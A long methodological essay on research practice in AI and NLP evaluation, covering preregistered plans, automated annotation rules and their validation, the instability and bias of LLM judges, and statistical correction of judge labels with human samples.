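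Pham and Tran's registered test also shows the benefit of a fixed plan. They wrote their hypotheses to a hashed file and ran the frozen system once on two outside data sets. It beat most of its rivals on the first. On the second, which consisted of questions about housing law, the larger of their two models scored 2.0 with their system and 11.4 with an ordinary prompt. They also identify the two rival methods they added after registering. Without the plan, they could have dropped the housing questions without readers knowing.

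Even a clear and reasonable scoring rule can determine which model wins. In one of Zhang's tests, language models had to work out the laws of an imaginary world. A trial counted as a pass only if the laws were right and the model had organised them well. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, and GPT-5.5 passed two. If only correctness had counted, GPT-5.5 would have passed all five and Claude Opus 4.7 would still have passed three. Either standard is defensible. With a dated plan, readers can be confident that nobody picked the standard after the test to favour a model, but they still have to judge which standard suits their purpose.

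### Practical objections

Horton and colleagues, as Vaccaro quotes them, doubt that registration is worthwhile for experiments on language models. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register. The expense of recruiting people discourages psychologists from trying a hundred versions of a study, but researchers experimenting on a language model have no similar deterrent. Reviews of existing research are also cheap to redo, and registering them is now widely accepted.

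Horton and colleagues have a point, because low costs help critics too. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, all 2,430 versions of Vaccaro's anchoring experiment would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. When a study is this cheap, researchers could run every defensible version and publish all the results, which would tell readers more than a single registered version. But they would still have to decide which versions were defensible, and it would help to decide that before running any of them.

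A second objection is that dishonest researchers can fake a plan by finding the result first and registering afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can always lie, but argues that making a false statement on a public record is riskier than saying nothing, particularly if they must also share their raw outputs. For language models, Thomas and colleagues' design is a stronger answer because it does not require trusting anyone's account of the confirmatory run.

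Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed in 2021 that researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) should register their studies, to discourage fishing for results and to get more negative results published. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux responded in 2023 with a dialogue, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. Concerns raised in it include that registration could tilt the field towards confirming what people already expect, make researchers less willing to take risks, and encourage them to claim ideas they have barely begun to test. According to the dialogue, authors must also be able to reclassify a registered hypothesis as exploratory.

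The usual reply is that registration restricts what researchers may call a test, and leaves them free to explore. A student in Hofman and colleagues' trial feared that the forms would have ruled out an earlier project on how language models work, then realised that the project had been exploratory and needed no registration. The researchers who discovered that an edited language model kept digressing to Belarus did so through an open-ended search, then tested such differences on new prompts. The rules do allow this freedom, but if reviewers come to treat exploratory work as weak, authors will have a reason to avoid it or disguise it. Conferences could reduce that pressure by accepting some studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried this in 2020 and 2021, though Hofman and colleagues note that it is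 harder to organise because each plan needs qualified reviewers.

Shared code lets anyone rerun an experiment, which many machine-learning researchers would say is enough, but Vaccaro answers that it reproduces only the path the authors took and omits the prompts, models and settings they abandoned. The authors already know what those were, but reviewers short of time will rarely search for them. Rerunning the code also would not have caught Singh's mistake with the newest test runs, because the faulty program would have given everyone the same wrong set of results. Only a comparison with the written plan revealed that 11 pairs of models were missing.

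## The case for pre-specified, automated annotation rules

Even if a plan registers a rule in words, someone still has to apply it to each item. If the bank's plan says that legal threats count as urgent, an annotator has to decide whether "my solicitor will enjoy hearing this" is a threat. With an automated annotation rule, a program labels every item, or assigns it to a slice, with no further human judgement about the item. For example, the bank could count a complaint as a legal threat if it contains the word "solicitor", "lawyer", "court" or "sue".

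When to write a rule and who applies it are separate decisions, so there are four combinations:

| | A person labels each item | A program labels every item |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed before the results | Annotators follow a rubric that the bank registered in March | The bank runs a word list that it registered in March |
| Rule fixed after the results | The team rereads the complaints its classifier missed and relabels some | The team edits the word list until recall looks good |

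### The four combinations in practice

*TalkTag* (Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues, 2026) includes a case of post hoc, manual labelling. The researchers trained a language model to mark grammatical errors in transcripts of children's speech, such as "goed" for "went", and counted how often its output exactly matched a reference annotation. When the two differed, a reviewer judged them without knowing which came from the model, and the researchers used those judgements to update the share of exact matches. Hiding the source kept the reviewer from favouring the model, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise the score.

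Even with a rubric fixed in advance, coders must use judgement to assign each label. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a published rubric for classifying politicians' statements about European summits as claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame or merely describing. The original coders, who had trained together, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (alpha corrects agreement for chance, and 1 is perfect). Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. One passage of the rubric treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed them to count as claiming credit. A coder who knew which label helped a favoured system could have cited the rubric to justify it.

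A program removes that freedom for each item, but its author can rewrite the rule until they like the result. Wu and colleagues designed Errudite so that users could adjust their queries by quick trial and error. In their user study, two participants noticed the same kind of borderline case, and one refined a query to exclude it while the other decided to keep it. Someone looking for a flattering rule can make the same kind of adjustment, and a program makes the search much faster. Ten candidate words for the bank's list allow 1,023 lists, and a program could calculate recall under all of them in seconds, while annotators would need years to relabel 2,000 complaints that many times.

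In *Co-speech Gesture Attribute Annotation with 3D Human Mesh Recovery*, Yung and Naufilr (2026) automated their annotation rules and fixed them before testing them. Their program uses a 3D skeleton estimated from video to label ten physical features of the gestures people make while talking. For example, it labels an upper arm as touching the body if the angle between them is below 8° and the elbow is within 0.7 shoulder widths of the torso. They adjusted these thresholds on 353 gestures, partly by watching videos of the program's mistakes, then ran the final version once on 2,020 others. Its average agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.63, compared with 0.81 between two human annotators. The same nine speakers appear in both sets of gestures, so the rules may do worse on new people.

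### The argument

The case for combining an early date with a program runs as follows:

1. A fixed rule applies equally to all systems.
2. It covers every item, and not only the errors.
3. Other people can rerun it.
4. It leaves nobody a choice about any single item once the results are visible.
5. A team that fixed such a rule before seeing any results therefore cannot steer the labels towards the result it wants, and outsiders can check that it applied the rule as written.

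The conclusion depends on the early date as well as the four premises. A word list written in June could satisfy all four premises and still be the one list in a thousand with the best recall. The premises also need qualifying.

### Equal rules, unequal effects

A program can apply one rule to every system and still put some of them at a disadvantage. For example, a checker that looks for the answer after the word "Answer" will mark a correct number wrong if a model puts it in a box instead. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used to rank open language models on a public leaderboard, partly by their answers to mathematics problems. It checked every model's answers with the same program. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that when Hugging Face replaced that program, the top four models kept their places, but some others rose by 200 places or more. Derivatives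 of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, were among the main beneficiaries.

Even rare errors distort a comparison if they affect one system more than another, as could happen with the matching rule that accepted "York" for "New York City". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites the more general result that estimates stay biased, however small the average error, if labelling errors are correlated with what a researcher is comparing. A team should therefore measure a rule's error rate separately for each system.

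### Every item, and not only the errors

Four of the ten participants in the Errudite study independently suspected that BiDAF, a question-answering model, was easily distracted. When the answer should have been a person, BiDAF seemed to pick the wrong person from the passage. For example, it could name John Debney, who arranged the 1996 *Doctor Who* theme, as the creator of the 2005 version, when the correct answer was Murray Gold. Wu and colleagues expressed the suspicion as a five-line query and recorded how often BiDAF was exactly right as they added each condition.

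| Lines applied | Condition added | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | All questions | 68% |
| 1 | The correct answer is an entity, such as a person or a date | 80% |
| 1–3 | The passage has more words of that type than the correct answer does, so it offers a rival | 79% |
| 1–4 | The model's answer is of the same type | 88% |
| 1–5 | The model's answer shares no words with the correct one | 0%, by definition |

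The full query matches 192 questions, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. Someone who read only those would find that every one looked like a case of distraction. But line 5 limits the query to wrong answers. Without that line, BiDAF gets 88% of the matching questions exactly right. The 192 are therefore at most about 12% of the matches, so there are at least 1,500 or so.

But the 88% is inflated, because a correct answer always has the right type, so line 4 removes some wrong answers and no correct ones. Lines 1 to 3 do not depend on the model's answer, so the 79% is a better guide. It is barely below the 80% for all entity questions, but that 80% includes the questions with rivals. If nine in ten entity questions had a rival, accuracy on the rest would be about 89%, and distraction would matter. A direct test would compare questions that have a rival with questions that have none.

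Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rivals caused the errors. They replaced BiDAF's wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a "#" and ran the model again. It answered 91 correctly, gave a different wrong answer to 56, and chose the same place in the passage, including the "#", for the other 45. Rivals therefore cause some of BiDAF's mistakes, although it usually answers correctly when they are present. After building similar groups, participants who had believed that rivals distract the model either dropped the idea or revised it.

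A program applies its rule to every item, but a rule with a line like the fifth still covers only failures. Items can also drop out before the rule is applied. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 27 papers from leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts. One paper discarded the texts that triggered a content filter, and another kept prompting the model until it gave a number. If the discarded texts differ from the rest, the remaining labels describe a different population.

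Premise 3, that others can rerun the rule, depends on how much researchers publish. Only four of the 27 papers described the step that turns a model's free-text reply into a category or a number. Without that description, outsiders cannot reproduce the labels even if they have the prompt.

### Choices inside the ImageNet error classifier

Peychev and colleagues built their program for sorting ImageNet mistakes because review by an expert panel was slow and inconsistent. Whenever a model's prediction does not match the original label, the program works down a list and stops at the first explanation that fits:

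| Order | Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The predicted class includes the labelled one, as "tusker" includes African elephants | Correct |
| 2 | The predicted object is also in the picture, according to later labels | Correct |
| 3 | The two classes belong to the same group of similar things, such as cornet and French horn | Minor error |
| 4 | The picture shows something similar to the prediction that has no ImageNet class of its own | Minor error |
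| 5 | The picture is an untypical example of its class | Explainable error |
| 6 | The predicted class often appears alongside the true one, as skis do with ski masks | Explainable error |
| 7 | None of these | Severe failure |

They ran it on 962 models, far more than a panel could review. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of their mistakes were severe.

Premise 4 holds because all the decisions are in the list and nobody makes one about any single picture. For step 3, Peychev and colleagues sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups by hand, asking whether an untrained person could confuse the members. They acknowledge that the groups reflect their own judgement. Merging two groups would turn some severe failures into minor errors without any change in the models. They also chose to put the least severe explanation first.

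Step 5 also treats models unequally, because the program takes its list of untypical pictures from the panel's review of two models' errors. If both of those models recognised an odd-looking whistle, its picture is not on the list, and a third model's error on it cannot be excused by classing the picture as untypical.

To validate the program, Peychev and colleagues compared it with the panel on 378 errors by one model, all of which the panel had explained.

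| Panel's explanation | Errors | Program agreed | Program chose another explanation | Program found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 242 | 192 | 25 | 25 |
| No ImageNet class | 54 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Untypical example | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Often appear together | 52 | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 378 | 231 | 85 | 62 |

The program left 62 of the 378 errors (16.4%) unexplained and agreed with the panel on 231 of the other 316 (73.1%), which is 61% of the total. The panel attributed 217 of the 316 to confusion between similar classes, so a program that always gave that explanation would have agreed on 69%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.44 for the 316. The program is reasonably good at recognising confusion between similar classes, but it matched the panel on only seven of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to objects that often appear together.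 Its finding that such errors make up as much as 15% of the best models' mistakes on man-made objects therefore deserves little confidence.

The program is not always wrong when it disagrees with the panel. The researchers inspected the 85 errors that the two explained differently, and thought the panel's explanation was clearly better in only 32. But they were judging their own program, and blinded outside reviewers would have been more convincing. Agreement on a second model was almost the same, at 74.1%.

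The categories in this rule came from the errors of two models, so the rule is post hoc for those two. It is pre-specified for any model trained after the code was released, and a developer who dislikes the result cannot quietly change the categories.

### Consistent and wrong

A rule can satisfy all four premises and still measure the wrong thing. In Zhang's physics tests, a program could check whether a model had used a banned term such as "density", but one model wrote "heavier per equal volume", which means the same thing. The gesture rules had a similar problem. For the horizontal direction from the shoulder to the hand, their agreement with the human labels was 0.40, while agreement between the annotators was 0.68. Yung and Naufilr think the annotators judged only the stroke, the central and meaningful part of a gesture. The program measured the whole clip, so it could count the hand's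 approach as part of the gesture.

Rerunning a rule does not reveal such faults. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model rate 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for how much concern they expressed. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99, where 1 means identical ratings. The correlation between these ratings and the same organisations' answers to survey questions about their concerns was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights. The ratings may be a good measure of what organisations choose to emphasise in public, but they are a poor measure of what organisations report in a survey, and all five runs share this fault.

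SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, accepts an AI agent's code if it passes the project's automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the accepted code, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The code came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions. LeadDev adds that the review was blind and included human-written code already known to be good. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests may also reject valid solutions, because the tests were written to check one particular change.

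This is the most serious objection to automated rules, and fixing the rule earlier does nothing to answer it. The answer is to compare the rule with human labels, under conditions that prevent the annotators from simply confirming it:

1. Draw the sample from all the items, including those the rule did not mark, and from every system.
2. Hide the rule's labels, the systems' names and their scores.
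3. Have at least two people label each item independently from the same written definition.
4. Publish the full table of agreements and disagreements for each system.

*SWE-sweep* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find and fix bugs, shows why it matters which items people check. Language models selected the bugs according to written criteria. Four people then judged 50 of the selected bugs before seeing the models' reasoning, and at least three of them accepted the bug in 94% of cases. This is good evidence that the selected bugs are suitable, but it doesn't show whether the models also rejected suitable bugs, because the sample included no rejected ones.

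Suppose the bank tests its word list on 5,000 older complaints. The list marks 60 of them, and annotators find that 42 are real legal threats. Several of the other 18 were marked because they mention a branch employee named Sue. The annotators also check a fifth of the 4,940 unmarked complaints and find four threats, which suggests about 20 in all. The list therefore classifies more than 99% of complaints correctly but misses about a third of the threats (20 of roughly 62). The estimate of 20 is uncertain, because finding four in the sample is compatible with about five to 50 overall, so measuring how often a list misses a rare category requires a large sample of unmarked items.

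Many studies check far less than this. Desai and colleagues counted 50 measurement tasks in their 27 papers and found no reported validation for eight of them. Some others relied on tiny samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. Human labels can also be unreliable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders agreed on over 85% of the texts in each set, but alpha was below 0.45. Researchers cannot use human labels to confirm that a program measures a category correctly if people cannot agree on that category.

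### When to prefer an expert

The gesture study suggests testing a rule by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. For hand height, the figures were 0.91 and 0.96, so a program can annotate it. For hand shape, they were 0.24 and 0.70, so a researcher who needs that feature should pay human annotators.

Experts are also better when a label depends on meaning that the program cannot measure. For example, when a speaker counts on the fingers of one hand with the other, both hands move, but the annotators labelled the gesture one-handed. If there are only 40 urgent phone calls to sort, reading them also takes less time than writing and validating a rule.

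Even specialists can disagree, however. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of language that expresses evaluation, found too little agreement to rely on either human or machine labels for training a classifier. The researchers also struggled to assess the labels because they did not know which words the annotators had reacted to. Experts should therefore mark the words that support each label. They should also work from a definition fixed in advance, without seeing any system's score.

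A team can combine automated and human annotation by letting programs label everything and sending doubtful cases to a person. Zhang used two language models as judges. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs in a round, a person decided every disputed case. This saves a lot of work, but the person never sees cases in which both judges made the same mistake. Having the person also check a random sample of undisputed cases would expose some of these mistakes.

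### Writing the rule down

Even a well-validated rule will eventually need changing, so researchers should specify the procedure for changing it before they need it. Tai and Li propose one for rubrics that language models apply. Researchers find the categories with the most errors on one set of documents and read five to ten examples of each problem. They then decide whether the fault lies with the model, the reference labels, the wording of the rubric, or a question of meaning that the rubric leaves open. Only a fault in the wording justifies a revision at this stage. They record the old text, the new text, the reason and the expected effect, then test the revision on documents they have not used. They may not make further changes in response to the results of that test.

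Tai and Li tried this on a rubric for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. Under the rubric, a body found with bullet wounds counted as an assassination, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. They added a requirement that something suggest this, and defined the "other" category more clearly. On 1,045 unused reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They left another weak category alone because near-identical reports of soldiers destroying militants' hideouts had different reference labels. They also warn that a higher F1 shows only a closer match with the existing labels, and that subject experts must decide what a category should mean.

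The bank could specify its rule for legal threats like this, after correcting the faults in the first word list and testing the new one on fresh complaints:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find complaints that threaten legal action, so that the bank can report recall with and without them |
| Rule | Mark a complaint if it contains "solicitor", "lawyer", "court", "small claims" or "legal action" in any capitalisation, or "sue" in lower case |
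| Coverage | Every complaint in the test set, for every classifier. Report the number of blank files |
| Exceptions | If a complaint is not in English, one of the bank's lawyers decides without seeing any classifier's output |
| Version | 2.0, registered on 2 March with a hash of the program, before any classifier ran on the test set. Version 1.0 also marked complaints about an employee called Sue |
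| Validation | Two annotators labelled 5,000 fresh complaints without seeing the rule's labels. The rule marked 55, of which 47 were threats, and missed nine |
| Amendments | Look for faults only in complaints outside the test set. Record the old wording, new wording, reason and expected effect, then validate on fresh complaints. If any classifier already has a score, rescore all of them and publish both versions |

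## The choices that remain inside an automated instrument

The bank's rule for legal threats is a short program, and anyone who runs it on the same complaints will get the same labels. But it missed nine of the 56 threats in its last validation, and no list of words will reliably find customers who have lost access to money. For labels that depend on meaning, a team can train a classifier on examples labelled by people, or prompt an LLM judge. With either method, the team has more choices to make and can hold less of the procedure fixed.

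| | Word list or other fixed code | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team chooses | The words and how to match them | The labelled examples, the kind of model, the training settings and the threshold | The model, the prompt, the settings, the output format and how to turn replies into labels |
| What can drift | The way customers write | The way customers write | The way customers write, and also the model and the servers it runs on |
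| What the team can freeze | Everything | The trained model, its data and its software | The prompt and settings, but the model only if the team can download it |
| Same label on a rerun | Yes | Yes, with the same software | Usually |

A frozen classifier can still give a misleading score. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, discuss RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers retrain to sort texts into categories. Its F1 score on one task can be 0.81 or 0.90, depending on which labelled texts are used for training and which for testing. A team that freezes one split will get the same score every time, but that score will still depend partly on the luck of the split. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend dividing the data into ten parts, testing on each part after training on the other nine, and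 doing this for ten random divisions. The team then reports the average and spread of the 100 scores.

Some choices in using an LLM judge look too minor to mention, such as the number of reviews in each request. In the peer-review task that Thomas and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a basic prompt classified none of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received one review per request, and 13 when it received ten per request.

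### The same judge, run again

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much an LLM judge's verdicts change when the same evaluation is repeated unchanged. Yorke used 500 requests from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult user requests. The answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, stayed the same throughout. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are level.

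In October 2026, Yorke ran the default instructions three times on one day, with the model version fixed and the temperature set to zero, at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. The scores were similar, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But the test-retest disagreement, the share of requests whose outcome changes when the same instrument is run again unchanged, averaged 21.2% across pairs of runs.

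The score hardly changed between the first two runs because the shifts nearly cancelled out, with 56 requests moving towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most of these shifts were in close comparisons. When the judge had been evenly balanced in a separate run, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had clearly preferred one answer.

Someone who only wants to know which of the two models is better can largely ignore this, but it matters much more to a team that uses individual verdicts to choose training examples or flag answers for a safety review. Rankings of many models are also less stable than a comparison of two. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini on a leaderboard with 27 other models, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th across the three runs.

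### Subtracting test-retest disagreement

Yorke also tested seven other sets of instructions, for eight setups in all. Each setup combined one of two sets of judging criteria (Arena-Hard's own, or criteria that put accuracy first), one of two output formats (reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict label alone) and one of two task descriptions (none, or a statement that the task was coding assistance). Rerunning the original instructions would have changed about 21% of the outcomes, so if a new setup changes 27%, the new instructions cannot account for the whole difference.

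Yorke therefore subtracts the average test-retest disagreement of the two setups:

excess = share of outcomes that differ between A and B − (disagreement of A with itself + disagreement of B with itself) / 2

For the label-only setup, this is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2, or 28.2 percentage points.

| Setup, compared with the default | Change in score | Outcomes that differ | Setup's own test-retest disagreement | Excess |
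|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first and label only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

The reason for averaging becomes clear from a single request. Suppose that setup A gives a win, tie or loss with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and that setup B gives them with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. If the runs are independent, A and B differ with probability 1 − Σ*pq*, while A differs from itself with probability 1 − Σ*p*² and B from itself with probability 1 − Σ*q*². The expected excess is then

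½ Σ(*p* − *q*)²

This is zero if the two setups have the same probabilities, however unstable both of them are, and positive otherwise.

A setup can therefore show an excess simply by being more consistent. If A calls a request a win half the time and a tie half the time, and B always calls it a tie, they differ in 50% of comparisons. A disagrees with itself 50% of the time and B never does, so their average self-disagreement is 25% and the excess is 25 points. Yorke counts this as an effect of the instructions, which is reasonable because B treats the request differently. Subtracting only the default setup's disagreement with itself would reduce the label-only excess to 20.5 points and make the effect of the coding description indistinguishable from zero.

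The label-only setup was far more repeatable than the default, but it produced ties on 43.5% of the requests, up from 18.5%. Yorke had almost no correct answers to check against, so the study doesn't show which setup judged better. The label-only prompt also left out several other instructions, such as telling the judge to write its own answer first, so removing the explanation may not have caused the difference.

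### Why a frozen prompt is not a fixed instrument

A team that registers its judge's exact prompt can still get different labels when it runs the judge again later. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judges with fixed versions and a temperature of zero each judged the same items ten times. On average, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed between two runs, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

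The likely cause is how companies run their models. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A company's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can affect the order of the additions. Usually this makes no difference, but if two words are almost equally probable, a tiny change can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may then be different. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis and did not test it. It would fit with the stability of Yorke's label-only setups, since a judge that writes only a label produces fewer words that could change.

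Yorke's 21.2% is more than twice the highest rate Ayyagari found. Yorke deliberately chose two nearly equal models, so many verdicts were close calls, and each outcome depended on two verdicts, either of which could change. In both studies, averages varied less than the individual results behind them. Ayyagari's main judge produced the same top three and top five models in all ten runs. But with two less stable judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

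A fixed model version can also become unavailable. The platform Ayyagari used withdrew an older Gemini model during the study, which ended a planned comparison. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that some model names, such as those ending in "latest", refer to whatever version is current. They prefer models that researchers can download, because a stored copy can still be used to check the result later.

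Even a perfectly stable judge can be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that compared pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges they reran, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest tendency of all 21 to favour an answer because of its position. Swapping the two answers reveals this bias, while rerunning the judge on the same order would not.

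### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to find out whether customers report urgent problems more often by phone than by email. A judge can be accurate overall and still give the wrong answer to such a question. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 emails and 100 of 1,000 phone calls are urgent, and a judge misses half of the urgent calls but labels everything else correctly. Its accuracy is 97.5%, yet its labels show 10% of emails and only 5% of calls as urgent. That gap is more than four standard errors wide, and labelling more complaints would only make the false difference look more certain. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a medical example, in which an LLM that labels patients' records for a side effect must have the same error rate in the treatment and comparison groups.

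Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with each set of LLM labels, and counted a conclusion from LLM labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

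"LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, even if the researcher meant no harm. The accidental and deliberate versions are measured differently. The accidental risk is the chance that one reasonable configuration, picked at random, leads to a wrong conclusion. The measure for the deliberate version is whether any of the configurations tested would give the wrong conclusion that a dishonest researcher wanted.

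| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o with one prompt picked at random | At least one of all the models and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 94.4% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 98.1% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 68.3% |

The risk of reaching a wrong conclusion by accident was about 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest. The 31% is an average of two rates, which for GPT-4o were 26% for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and 36% for those where they showed one. Wrong conclusions would therefore be more common in a field that mostly tests real effects than in one that mostly tests nonexistent ones.

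Even with only the seven best models, at least one configuration gave a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses where there was no true difference. A reviewer would have little reason to object to any of those models. Each configuration gave a false positive about 27% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, at least one would have given a false positive for practically every such hypothesis. The actual figure is lower because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

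The human labels are an imperfect standard. A hypothesis counts as having no difference if the human labels give a p-value above 0.05, but there may have been too few texts to detect one. When that p-value was just above 0.05, LLM labels gave "false positives" nearly 70% of the time, and some of these may have been real differences. Baumann and colleagues report that their risk estimates changed little when they allowed for this uncertainty. The figures for deliberate selection depend less on the human labels being right, because a researcher who can get both answers to a question can choose either one, regardless of which is correct.

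### Do newer models solve the problem?

The strongest models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are now well behind the best. Thomas and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, using 20 released between August 2025 and May 2026. In their peer-review task, the 14 models released before the researchers registered their plan gave a false finding in 21 of 137 usable combinations of model and configuration. The six released afterwards did so in two of 60.

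That is a real improvement, but it comes from a single question with a known answer of zero. The food-diary task, which had a low threshold, showed no such decline. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared labels from newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on three sets of political texts. They ran the same regression each time and found that changing only the source of the labels could reverse the direction of the estimated effect. Better models will make fewer errors, but a comparison between groups can still be wrong if the remaining errors fall mostly on one group.

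### How much does the prompt matter?

Baumann and colleagues also looked for factors that predict a wrong conclusion and found that the type of prompt hardly mattered. All their factors together explained 15% of the variation, and the prompt accounted for little more than 0.1% of that 15%. This seems hard to reconcile with the HarmBench study, in which 12 prompts for one judge gave harmful-response rates from 13% to 38% for the same answers, or with the 28 points in Yorke's study.

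The HarmBench study measured a rate, Yorke measured changes in individual verdicts, and Baumann and colleagues measured whether a comparison between two groups led to the right conclusion. A prompt can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. Suppose one prompt marks 10% of emails and 20% of calls as urgent, and a looser prompt marks 20% and 30%. With equal numbers of emails and calls, the overall rate rises from 15% to 25%, but the gap between them stays at ten points.

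The analysis by Baumann and colleagues would also miss much of the effect of prompts. It recorded only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief, so two paraphrases of the same kind counted as identical. It treated label accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt produced better labels, the analysis attributed the benefit to accuracy. It also measured average effects, so a paraphrase that corrected one conclusion and spoiled another would show no effect, even though someone who wanted a particular result could choose the wording that produced it.

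Careful prompting therefore does not guarantee a correct finding, but that does not make it safe to change the prompt's wording after seeing the results.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Letting several LLMs vote is a weak safeguard when they make the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tried five LLM configurations on about 2,900 tweets by American politicians, which people had labelled civil or uncivil. All five mislabelled the same 298 tweets. On average, any two shared about half of their combined errors, four times as many as if their errors had been unrelated. RoBERTa, trained on human labels, labelled 182 of the 298 correctly, but the five LLMs would have outvoted it every time.

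A random sample of human labels is a better check, and it can also correct the result. Suppose a judge marks 30% of 10,000 outputs as harmful. The team picks 400 outputs at random and has people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. In this sample, the judge marked 31% as harmful and the people marked 25%. The judge's rate is six points too high in the sample, so the team subtracts six points from the overall rate:

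corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample) = 30% + (25% − 31%) = 24%

The team could report the human rate of 25%, but that is probably a little high too, because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of outputs that the judge labels harmful than the full set does (31% against 30%).

The general formula also covers samples in which some outputs had a better chance of selection than others. Let *f* be 1 if the judge marks an output as harmful and 0 if not, let *h* be the same for the human label, and let π be the output's chance of entering the sample. With *N* outputs in total:

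corrected rate = (1/*N*) × [sum of *f* over all outputs + sum of (*h* − *f*)/π over the sampled outputs]

In the example, π is 400/10,000, or 4%, for every output, so each disagreement in the sample represents 25 outputs. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this idea from rates to regressions.

The correction works even if the judge is poor, but it depends on these assumptions:

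1. The team knows every output's chance of entering the sample, and no chance is zero. A sample of only the doubtful cases would not do.
2. The human labels are right. If the annotators share a misunderstanding, the corrected rate will contain it.
3. The judge's labels in the sample come from the same run as the rest. If the team reruns the judge on new outputs after its provider has updated it, the old correction may no longer apply.
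4. The sample is large enough for each comparison. If the judge is harsher on one system than on another, the team needs a separate correction for each.

The correction also does not change individual labels. The team in the example knows that about 24% of the outputs are harmful, but not which of the judge's 3,000 "harmful" verdicts are wrong.

### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

The corrected rate is less precise when the judge and the people disagree more often. With 400 sampled outputs, the human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points if the judge and the people disagree on 12% of those outputs, and 2.7 points if they disagree on 30%. In this example, the judge's labels improve precision only if the disagreement rate is below about 19%. Some methods avoid losing precision by giving the judge's labels less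 weight when they are less reliable.

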